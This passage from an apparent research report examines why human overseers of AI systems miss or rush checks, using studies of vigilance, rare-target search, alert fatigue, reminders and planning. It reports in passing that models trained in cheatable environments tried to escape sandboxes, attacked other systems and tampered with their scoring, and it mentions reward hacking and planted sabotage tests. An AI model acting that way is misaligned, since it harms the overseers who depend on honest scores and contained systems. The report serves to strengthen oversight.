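In their disclosures, none of the AI developers attributes a missed check to a changed routine. The closest case is OpenAI's, in which the people handling alerts apparently hadn't heard about the agents' message board. The rest of this section is therefore an inference from cockpit work to office work.

When a public holiday falls on a Friday, the engineer decides to read that week's transcripts on Monday instead, which turns a habit into a one-off intention. Monday has none of Friday's cues, and its own routine competes for attention. The habit resumes the following Friday, but it prompts the engineer to read the new week's transcripts. The holiday week's transcripts may never be read, just as the pilots who had passed the usual point for calling the tower were unlikely to remember the call later.

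When an engineer leaves the team, the successor may get a note to "read the transcripts weekly" but no mention of what reminded the predecessor to do it, such as a colleague's message that the agent's weekly run had finished. The colleague may keep sending that message to the predecessor's old address. Even a successor who receives it may not connect it with the review, because that connection comes from repetition.

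If managers bring a release forward by a week, the team has less time between the last change to the model and the release, and may run through the checklist as the Dallas crew did, giving the answers that are normally true. Delaying a release is also risky, though this is easier to overlook. The team remembers having done its pre-release evaluations, but if developers keep changing the model during the extra weeks, those results describe an earlier version, and nothing prompts anyone to repeat the tests.

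When a new model version replaces the old one, the engineer is in a similar position to the crew who had to turn to 330 degrees instead of 300. Most of the work is the same, so the engineer may run last month's script with last month's settings, or look at a dashboard that still shows the old version. The engineer has remembered the check but done it the usual way. This may be the hardest of the four to detect, because the log will contain a normal-looking result.

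In each of these cases, somebody knows about the change in advance, or at least on the day, so these cases are easier to prepare for than an ordinary lapse. When managers move a release date, they can ask which checks the old date prompted and what will prompt each one now. A check that now relies on someone remembering it has become a one-off intention.

A team could find out whether this pattern holds for its own work by marking in its log each week in which the routine changed. For example, a team with ten weekly checks might miss 25 of the 520 in a year, ten of them in seven weeks when the routine changed. Its miss rate would be 14% in those weeks (10 of 70) and about 3% in the rest (15 of 450), a difference large enough to be worth acting on. But a moved release also leaves people short of time, so they may have remembered some of those ten checks and decided to skip them.

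## Why do people skip or rush checks that they remember?

An engineer who is supposed to review transcripts on Friday can open them on time but only skim them, or dismiss the reminder and go back to preparing a release. In both cases the engineer remembered the check, so a better reminder won't help.

Part of the explanation comes from experiments, which show that attention fades during monitoring and that people often overlook rare problems. Most of these experiments used simulated cockpits, X-ray images or mammograms. The evidence that reviewers have too much to read comes mainly from software companies' records and staff surveys, with some from Anthropic's account of its own product.

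### Watching a system that nearly always works

People are bad at watching for something that seldom happens. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, cites several studies in which people could not pay attention effectively for hours at a time, and many experiments in which people became worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watched.

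Trust in a system also leads people to check it less. This effect is called automation complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the best-known experiment, which Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated plane and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteers had to notice and step in. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths.

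When the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied, so they could evidently see the failures well enough. When they had three tasks, they seem to have learned that the gauges mostly didn't need attention, and focused on the steering and the fuel.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid gave no warning. This bias affected teams as well as individuals.

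Accountability may do more than instructions to stop people from skipping or rushing checks. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The paper proposes requiring AI researchers to explain to an independent auditor, without help from an AI model, work they have approved. Nobody has yet tested whether such audits would make researchers read more carefully.

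The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Someone who checks a very reliable system as often as they should will still miss a failure now and then. To call a reviewer complacent, we need to know how often they should have looked. That was easy to judge for the operator in Tempe, who had her eyes off the road for a third of the trip, but it is much harder for someone who samples transcripts once a week.

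### Problems that hardly ever turn up

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

When targets are rare, people seem to give up searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. They may also miss some targets because they press a key too hastily. In one later experiment, people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer. With more cluttered images, however, people who could correct their last answer still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

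Radiologists show this effect in their daily work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' workload. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers warn against relying on any single study, but this one is unusually close to real working conditions.

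People are also more likely to miss a type of problem that they rarely see. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game on their phones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Break-ins were even rarer in the evaluation runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026, at six in 141,006, or about 0.004%. Reading a transcript is different from searching a picture, so the miss rates will probably differ, but a reviewer who has never seen a break-in will probably be tempted to stop reading early.

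Airport security services have tried to make screeners see threats more often. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, the machine shows that it was a test. It also alerts screeners who miss the threat.

Few real bombs turn up, so it is hard to measure whether planted images help screeners find them. The best evidence comes from the laboratory. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to correct the prevalence effect had failed but one had worked. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets later, when targets were rare. Targets were far more common in those bursts than planted images are at airports, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than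 for the airport practice. The bursts also worked by making people more willing to report a target, which tends to produce more false alarms.

Planted images are not enough on their own. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got banned items past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there had worked with planted images for years. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, so the result reflects the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray machines.

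An AI team could plant test transcripts in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and observes whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors, not the understanding of the people involved. For a reviewer who reads 90 transcripts a week, ten planted ones would raise the share with a problem to at least 10% and add about a tenth to the reading. At Wolfe's rates, the reviewer would then miss problems roughly half as often as when 1% of transcripts have one. The planted problems would have to vary, since Mitroff and Biggs's results suggest that practice in spotting stolen passwords may not help reviewers spot a sabotaged experiment. Someone would also need to keep a list of the planted transcripts so that none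 is reported as a real incident.

### More flags than people can read

When misbehaviour is rare, even a good automated monitor produces mostly false alarms, so reviewers who see only the flagged cases still rarely find a real one. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it will flag nine of the ten bad ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 99% of the time.

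When people get many alerts and most are false or unimportant, they develop alert fatigue and respond to the alerts less and less. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that with each additional reminder a records system showed during a patient's visit, primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept any given one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of analysts report burnout.

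The clearest account from an AI developer comes from Anthropic, which trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment is flawed, a model can get a high score without doing the task, and so learn to cheat. Anthropic had built an automated system to review all its environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and staff could no longer keep up with filtering or fixing the faulty ones.

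In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Each repaired environment had to pass review again before returning to training. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

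The backlog makes alert fatigue a plausible cause of these dismissals, but Anthropic doesn't say how many flags each reviewer handled, what share they dismissed, or whether the mistaken dismissals came when the backlog was worst. Rarity is a weaker explanation here than it would be for break-ins, because faulty environments were fairly common, at more than one in ten. Vague rules may have contributed, since Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

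Wrongly dismissing a flag could have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. A few wrongly dismissed flags would leave a much smaller share of such environments in training.

Code review provides much better data. Before an engineer's change goes into a company's shared code, a colleague normally reads and approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

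People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%. They left written comments on 21% of all changes, down from about 39%, and still approved about half without comment. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and to have reviewed the extra changes less carefully.

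Automated review filled much of the gap left by thinner human review, rising from about 19% of changes to 84%. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they point out that reversals are a coarse measure that misses many defects, and that the growing number of changes dilutes the share.

Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time wears people down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the company's programming agent asks permission to run certain commands, users approve 97% of the requests. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of refusing.

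Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Most testers approved the command even when they were fresh, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failures.

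Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in making human approval look bad. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Still, many users have also decided to do without some of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran the agent from the command line had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

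### Deadlines and quiet weeks

Reviewers often know that they are rushing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, mostly engineers. 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. Of those who could compare, 47% said that these less thorough reviews had become more common since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 19% said less common. About 9% of the people invited took part. Those with the worst backlogs may have been more likely to respond, because they wanted to complain, or less likely, because they were too busy.

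In interviews, developers described pressure from colleagues waiting for approval. "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. Another mentioned the need to merge three changes a week, and some thought such numbers counted for more in performance reviews. A third complained that managers had not allowed for the time reviewing takes. Under these conditions, everyone notices the extra hour a careful review takes, and reviewers usually face no consequences for a careless one.

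People come to believe from experience that skipping checks is safe. In 2004 Hertwig and colleagues gave volunteers choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. When the volunteers read the odds, nearly two-thirds accepted the small certain loss. Fewer than a third accepted it when they had to learn the odds by trying each option as often as they liked. Many in this second group had rarely or never seen the large loss when they tried the risky option. Doing a Friday review is like accepting the small certain loss, and an engineer who skips it learns the risk as the second group did, from weeks in which nothing goes wrong.

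### Does normalisation of deviance fit an AI case?

Organisations can learn this lesson too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Damage recurred on later flights, sometimes worse, and each safe return helped to widen the range of damage that the engineers regarded as normal. Challenger then launched on an unusually cold morning, and a seal failed.

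Vaughan's meaning of "normalization of deviance" is narrower and more worrying than the common use of the term for any shortcut that becomes a habit. In her account, the engineers and managers followed the official procedures for accepting a risk, rather than knowingly breaking the rules to meet a schedule, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Her pattern requires a standard, a warning sign that conflicts with it, a shared decision that the sign is acceptable, and enough repetitions for that decision to become the new standard.

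On the published record, Anthropic's habit of reviewing only a sample of its evaluation transcripts does not fit this pattern. Sampling was the company's usual practice, and no one has shown that it replaced a stricter one or that staff explained away a warning. The dismissed environment flags come closer, because people saw those warnings and decided they were harmless. But Anthropic describes individual errors "in some cases", not a shared view that such flaws were acceptable, and in April it stopped the work to fix them. OpenAI's responders also accepted a true alert as normal for a hacking test in June 2026, but that was a single decision.

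The decline in reading code is the best candidate for a standard that has changed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. However, this case lacks a warning that people saw and accepted. The change also looks more like a decision than drift, and many of those involved defend it openly.

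Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many failures of AI systems become normal parts of a workflow before anyone recognises them as hazards. They call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". Their argument is close to Vaughan's, but the paper is a perspective piece without new data and doesn't establish how often such failures become normal. No public case from an AI developer has yet shown the whole pattern Vaughan described. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because Vaughan could draw on the records of a presidential commission, and outsiders have nothing comparable for an AI company.

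### When skipping a check makes sense

Some checks are not worth the time they take, so a reviewer may be right to skip them. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should likewise monitor AI agents heavily where the stakes are high and lightly elsewhere, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less watching than one that checks loan applications. Similarly, computer security teams began to log only a sample of network traffic, such as one packet in 1,000.

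People can decide whether a check is worth doing by estimating the chance that it will find a problem nothing else would catch in time, then multiplying that chance by the harm that finding the problem would avoid. They can compare the result with the downsides of doing the check, including the loss of other work the reviewer could have done.

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An engineer's time costs $150 an hour. In any week there is a 1 in 400 chance that the transcripts contain a serious problem that no other check will catch. An engineer who reads them properly takes two hours and finds such a problem 80% of the time, while one who skims them for 15 minutes finds it 30% of the time. The weekly chance of finding a problem is therefore 0.2% with a full reading and 0.075% with a skim.

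| Assumed harm avoided | Full reading: benefit minus $300 cost | Skim: benefit minus $37.50 cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1,000 − $300 = $700 | $375 − $37.50 = $337.50 | Read |
| $100,000 | $200 − $300 = −$100 | $75 − $37.50 = $37.50 | Skim |
| $10,000 | $20 − $300 = −$280 | $7.50 − $37.50 = −$30 | Skip |

Each choice, including the skim that managers usually disapprove of, is right for some level of harm. Which one is right depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well, especially the size of the harm. For the catastrophic risks that worry AI developers, the harm could be so large that even a tiny chance of finding a problem would justify the reading, or the chance could be so small that the time would be better spent on a different check.

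A run of weeks without a finding is much weaker evidence than it seems that a check can be skipped. If a missed problem would cause $500,000 of harm, a full reading pays for itself when it finds something more than 0.06% of the time, or about once in 1,667 weeks. Thirty weeks without a finding are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 9.5% a week. To show from quiet weeks alone that the rate was below 0.06%, the engineer would need nearly 5,000 of them, or about 96 years. Quiet weeks with one model are also weak evidence about the next, which may behave differently. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to review trusted colleagues' code less rigorously, but now reviews every change as rigorously as an intern's, because AI may have written it.

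The engineer is also badly placed to make this decision alone on a Friday afternoon. The engineer spends the two hours, but most of the harm from a missed problem would fall on other people. Colleagues may have dropped one of their own checks because they believe someone reads the transcripts. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its capability evaluations, it announced the change and gave its reasons, so others could object or add a check elsewhere. If an engineer quietly starts to skim, the log still shows a full review every week.

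## Which reminders reduce forgetting?

Reminders work best if they appear when it is time to act and stand out from everything else on the desk or screen. A note that stays in view all week may do nothing. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers manage planes on a simulated radar screen. Other laboratory studies have tested plans and objects used as cues, and large medical trials have tested computer prompts.

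### Signals and standing notes

Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, trained volunteers to accept planes entering their sector, hand over planes leaving it, and detect planes on course to come too close to each other. The volunteers had to accept certain target planes with a different action from the usual one. In two experiments, some volunteers had an on-screen aid listing the target planes and what to do with each.

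Volunteers forgot less often when the aid flashed as a target plane needed accepting. They also did better at their other work, because holding an intention in mind had been making them slower or less accurate. The flashing aid reduced this effect but did not remove it. An aid that showed the same information without signalling when to act was no better than no aid.

People in prospective memory experiments can nearly always repeat the instruction afterwards, so a note that repeats it tells them what they already know. *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory* (Vortac, Edwards and Manning, 1995), an earlier study that used a similar simulation, distinguished using a cue to trigger an action from using it to help someone recall what the action is. A standing note mostly helps with recall, and people have to remember to look at it.

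The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error*, which summarises a later review by Loft, gives a slightly more favourable view of standing notes, calling them "somewhat helpful". Volunteers in air traffic control studies still forgot roughly 20% of the key tasks with these notes. The error rate was far lower with flashing aids.

The signal also has to be specific to the task it is meant to prompt. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the flash was a good cue to hand over a plane but a poor cue to use a different key, because every departing plane flashed. A calendar chime that is identical for every meeting has the same weakness.

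*Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (Loft, Chapman and Smith, 2016) tested whether practice helps people remember an extra task. Without aids, practice reduced neither the errors nor the task's interference with other work. With aids, the interference disappeared as volunteers gained experience, but they still made some errors. In a second experiment, volunteers had aids, and their instructions did not present the extra task as a test of memory. They remembered it very reliably, and it did not interfere with their other work.

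The likely explanation is that people decide in advance how much attention a task will need. Volunteers who expected to rely on memory reserved some attention for remembering, while those who trusted the aid had no need to. This suggests that, if the system is reliable, a manager should tell the engineer "the system will show you when the transcripts are ready" rather than "whatever you do, don't forget the transcripts".

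A cue that stays in view can still work over very short delays. In McDaniel and colleagues' *Delaying Execution of Intentions* (2004), a simple on-screen cue overcame the harm that interruptions did to a postponed action, but the delays lasted only seconds. When a check is a week away, an engineer will probably stop noticing a sticky note on a crowded monitor within a few days.

### Rewriting the Friday reminder

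The psychologist James Reason proposed criteria for a good reminder in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002). It should attract attention at the critical time and be as close as possible, in time and distance, to the step it concerns. It should make clear what to do, when and where, and help people keep count of the steps so that they can see whether any are left.

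Suppose the engineer who reads transcripts every Friday has a recurring calendar entry that produces an email on Monday morning, headed "Transcripts". It meets none of the criteria well:

| What Reason recommends | The Monday email | A better reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Attract attention at the critical time | Arrives among forty other emails, four days early | Appears on the engineer's screen on Friday at 2 pm, in a colour the team uses for nothing else |
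| Be close to the task | In the inbox | In the tool where the engineer reads transcripts, or with a button that opens the sample |
| Make clear when and where to act | No time or place | "Start now in the transcript viewer and finish by 4 pm" |
| Make clear what to do | One word | "Read all 90 transcripts from this week's run. The model changed on Tuesday, so use the new settings" |
| Let people keep count | Nothing to mark off | A count of transcripts still unread, and a space for the findings |

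The line about the new settings matters because people often remember a task and then do it the usual way. *Prospective Memory in Workplace and Everyday Situations* (Dismukes, 2012) cites a study in which intrusions from habit caused 16% of computer programmers' prospective memory errors. A reminder that gives only the name of the check can't prevent these errors.

Sending the message when the weekly run ends would be better still, if the engineer can start then. If the message arrives during a meeting, the engineer has to remember to do the check afterward. The engineer therefore needs a way to postpone the message to a set time, when it should appear again.

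Reason's criteria are sensible, but they rest on less evidence than their popularity suggests. Albert, who summarised the paper for the journal that published it, describes three small studies. In the first, 95 people rated 15 steps that someone might omit while photocopying. In the second, 147 students listed how they remembered necessary tasks, most often with sticky notes, diary entries and lists. In the third, ten academic psychologists judged how well those methods met the criteria. None of the studies measured whether people with better reminders omitted fewer steps.

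In the photocopying study, people rated leaving the last original in the machine as the most common omission, as Reason had predicted. By then they have their copies, so the job feels finished. They had to remove each earlier page to make room for the next, but nothing forces them to remove the last one, and the lid hides it. Logging the Friday review is a similar step, because it comes after the interesting part is over. The prompt to record the findings should therefore appear when the engineer closes the last transcript, since the 2 pm message comes too early.

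### Plans that name the moment

People can also give themselves a cue by forming an implementation intention, a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* (2025), a review of help for stroke survivors, gives the example of someone who decides to take their medicine when they brush their teeth in the morning. The plan links the action to a situation the person is certain to encounter, which then brings the action to mind.

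The ordinary intention "I will read the transcripts on Friday" can be rewritten as an implementation intention: "When I get back to my desk after Friday lunch, I will open the transcript sample before I open my email." This changes a time-based intention into an event-based one and settles which of the two tasks comes first.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had the "if-then" form, when people cared about the goal, and when people rehearsed the plan.

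These tests cover many goals besides remembering, such as eating less or controlling one's emotions. In a 2015 meta-analysis limited to prospective memory, Chen and colleagues also found a benefit, which tended to be larger for older adults than for younger ones.

Suppose that each person's readiness to remember a check follows a bell curve and that planning shifts the whole curve. If people would otherwise remember half the time, an effect of 0.27 raises that to about 61% and an effect of 0.66 to about 75%. An engineer who already remembers a weekly Friday check 95% of the time misses 2.6 checks a year, and the same two effects would cut that to about 1.4 or 0.6. The absolute gain is small, but making the plan takes less than a minute.

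Dismukes reports larger effects, with plans improving performance by as much as two to four times in tasks such as exercising, taking medicine and doing homework. In 2002, Milne, Orbell and Sheeran asked students to exercise at least once in the coming week. Of those who wrote down when and where they would exercise, 91% reported doing so, compared with 38% of a control group. The task is similar in timing to a weekly safety check, but the students reported their own exercise, and those without a plan may have lacked motivation rather than forgotten.

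Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, co-wrote both large meta-analyses. Their findings may still be right, but the few studies of tasks most like a check at work deserve more weight than the average across all studies.

Plans can also fail because the cue never arrives, as happened with more than a third of the planned cues in the diary study of psychologists. An engineer who relies on Friday lunch as a cue needs a second one for weeks when there is no lunch. Plans may also not help someone who makes many at once. Dalton and Spiller (2012), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found that planning helped people who had one goal but not people who had several, apparently because detailed plans made them notice how hard it would be to fit everything in. Someone with ten weekly checks should probably make such plans only for the one or two they are most likely to forget.

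### An elephant on the desk

An object can serve as a reminder if people know in advance what it is for. In *Reminders Through Association*, Rogers and Milkman (2016) told people in a laboratory session that the researchers would donate to a food bank for anyone who picked up a paper clip when they collected their payment. Some also learned that a toy elephant would be on the desk to remind them. In that group, 74% took a paper clip, compared with 42% of the others.

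The effect was smaller in a café. Customers received a leaflet with a coupon that they could use on a later day, and some leaflets added that a toy alien would be standing by the till as a reminder. About 24% of the customers told about the alien used the coupon, compared with 17% of the rest. Many customers presumably did not return that day or did not want the discount, so a reminder could not have helped them.

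*Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type* (Peper et al., 2022) describes a process that might explain why the elephant works. When people see something they previously met in connection with an intention, it seems oddly familiar. They search their memory for the reason and find the intention. An object that someone sees every day would not prompt this search. Rogers and Milkman likewise found that a cue had to be distinctive to help.

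The engineer could therefore put something odd, such as a toy elephant, on the keyboard on Thursday evening. It has to go back in the drawer after the review, because it would stop working as a reminder if it stayed on the desk. The engineer also has to remember to put it out on Thursday, so a colleague or a program can provide the cue more reliably.

### Do people set enough reminders?

In most of these experiments the researchers provided the reminder, but at work people often have to decide whether to set one. The neuroscientist Sam Gilbert has studied this decision with a computer task. People drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag a few to a different side. They can set a reminder by moving one of these few circles close to its destination at the start, so that its position shows where it should go.

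*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2015) reports four online experiments of this kind with 1,196 people. Those who set reminders did better. People set them more often when they had more to remember and when they expected distractions. How well people did in the task weakly predicted whether they carried out an intention in their ordinary lives up to a week later.

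In related experiments, Gilbert found that people set reminders based on how confident they were in their memory, regardless of how good it was. A forgetful but confident engineer will therefore set too few.

In laboratory experiments, people set too many reminders on average. In a 2020 study, Gilbert and colleagues let participants choose between relying on memory for full points and using reminders for fewer points. Participants chose reminders more often than was best for their scores, partly because they underestimated their own memories. Reminders also saved effort, and in another experiment people relied on them less when their pay depended on the score.

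This finding shouldn't discourage anyone from setting a reminder for a safety check. The experimenters deliberately penalized the use of reminders, whereas a calendar entry takes a few seconds and a missed check can do great harm. At work, the main drawback is that each new reminder competes with the others for attention. The finding is also another reason for the schedule, rather than the engineer, to create the reminder, so that it appears however confident the engineer is of remembering.

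### When the reminder disappears

People who expect a reminder make less effort to remember on their own. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023), in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that people given a choice preferred to set reminders for their most valuable intentions, which freed their memory for the less valuable ones. When the researchers removed the reminders without warning, people remembered the less valuable intentions better than the valuable ones. An engineer who relies on calendar reminders for the most important checks will be least prepared to remember those checks if the calendar fails.

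People can make more errors with a reminder system that fails than with no reminders at all. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for simulated patients using prescribing software. The students made dangerous errors of the kind the software was designed to catch in 49% of cases without any alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software was running but wrongly gave no alert, they made such errors in 78% of cases. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

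These students failed to spot a danger rather than forgetting a scheduled task, but an engineer could draw the same false conclusion when a reminder doesn't appear. If the reminder has always appeared when transcripts were due, the engineer will assume there is nothing to read that week. The more a reminder helps, the more a team therefore needs to test it, especially after changing its calendar, its chat program or the person who owns the check.

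The benefit of a reminder can last after the reminders stop. Barbara Wilson and colleagues (2001) gave people with memory and planning problems, most of them after a brain injury, pagers that reminded them of everyday tasks such as taking medicine. More than 80% of those who completed the trial managed significantly more of their tasks with the pager, and most of these were still doing better seven weeks after returning it. The messages may have continued long enough for the tasks to become habits. The people in Gilbert's and Lyell's experiments had no time to form habits, and a check with a changing due date may never become habitual.

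### Computer prompts in medicine

Hospitals and clinics have tested reminders on a far larger scale than anyone else. Their record systems prompt doctors and nurses to give a vaccine, order a test or adjust a dose. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan et al., 2020) combined 108 controlled trials involving more than 1.2 million patients. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

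The improvement varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of the trials, it was between 10 and 62 points. Prompts tended to help more where few patients had been getting the recommended care. The effect on patients' health was much smaller and may have been zero.

Prompts probably do less in clinics than in laboratories because forgetting is only one reason patients don't get recommended care. A doctor may disagree with the advice, know that it doesn't suit this patient, or have no time to follow it. In a laboratory, everyone has agreed to do the extra task and has nothing more important to do. Results for an AI team will probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of its missed checks people forgot.

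Some evidence suggests that reminders work better when people have to respond to them. Arditi and colleagues (2012) reviewed 32 studies of computer-generated reminders delivered to clinicians on paper. Care improved by a median of 13.7 percentage points when the form had a space for the clinician's response, compared with 4.3 when it did not. These figures come from different sets of studies, so other differences between them may explain the gap. A response at least leaves a record that somebody saw the reminder. For a transcript review, the engineer should have to enter something that requires reading the transcripts, such as the oddest thing the agent did that week, because they could press "OK" without reading any.

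Adding reminders can reduce the total number that people act on. Suppose that someone acts on half of the reminders that come alone, and that this rate always falls by the 30% that Ancker and colleagues found for each further reminder in a visit. On average, they would act on 0.70 reminders out of two, 0.74 out of three, and only 0.60 out of five. Each reminder after the third would reduce the total.

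That calculation is valid only if the number of reminders is the cause, which the study could not establish. Visits with many reminders often involve very sick patients, which leaves the clinician less time for each reminder. Acceptance also fell with repetition, by a further 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that clinicians had already seen for the same patient. If the engineer gets the same message every hour until the review is done, they will probably learn to dismiss it.

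One alternative is a single list of whatever is still missing. *Summary Page* (2010) describes one for clinical research databases, where staff often leave fields blank. Staff who used the page corrected omitted data more often. However, the study was observational, so careful staff may have been more likely to use the page, and the paper calls for randomised trials. A Monday list of last week's unlogged safety checks would not prevent missed checks, but it could limit the delay to a few days.

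### Which features to insist on

Timing has the best support, because the flashing and standing aids carried the same information. Distinctiveness also has experimental support, from the toy elephant and from the unusual words in the original laboratory studies. The case for putting the reminder where the work happens is partly inference, since people can't notice a cue they never pass. The evidence for requiring a response comes mainly from comparisons between medical trials. Dismukes, who recommends most of these measures, points out that few have been tested in everyday settings.

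A reminder strong enough to break anyone's concentration can also distract an engineer handling a real incident, and Loft warns that ill-timed or overly frequent reminders may backfire. A team can reserve the most intrusive reminders for the few checks where a day's delay matters and give the other reminders at natural pauses in work.

Reminders don't help if nobody has been assigned the check. A weekly message asking someone in a channel of 12 people to read the transcripts still leaves the task unassigned. Reminders also don't help if the assigned person doesn't have two free hours on the afternoon before a release. If an engineer dismisses a well-timed reminder three Fridays in a row and gives "no time" as the reason each time, the manager should find the hours or openly cancel the check. A more insistent reminder would only hide the problem. For checks where dismissing the reminder is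 too dangerous, software can block the work until someone has done them.

Even an excellent reminder would not have prevented most of the failures that AI developers have disclosed, because a safeguard was off, nobody was assigned the task, or people misjudged an alert they had already seen.

None of the experiments and trials described here tested reminders for people who oversee AI systems, so the size of any benefit there is a guess. A company could measure it by randomly choosing each week which checks get the improved reminder and which keep the old one. If people forget 5% of checks and the new reminder halves that, the company needs about 900 checks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team with ten weekly checks would take about three and a half years to complete both groups, and longer if a few forgetful people account for most of the lapses. Including more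 teams would shorten the trial.

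## How much do checklists and second checkers reduce omissions?

Checklists reduce omissions, but many remain, and second checkers catch far fewer than one would expect with two careful people. In the best-known study of a checklist, surgical teams left out at least one of six basic safety steps for 66% of patients before they had the list and 43% afterwards. On ordinary airline flights, the other pilot corrected only about one in nine of the deviations from procedure that an observer noted.

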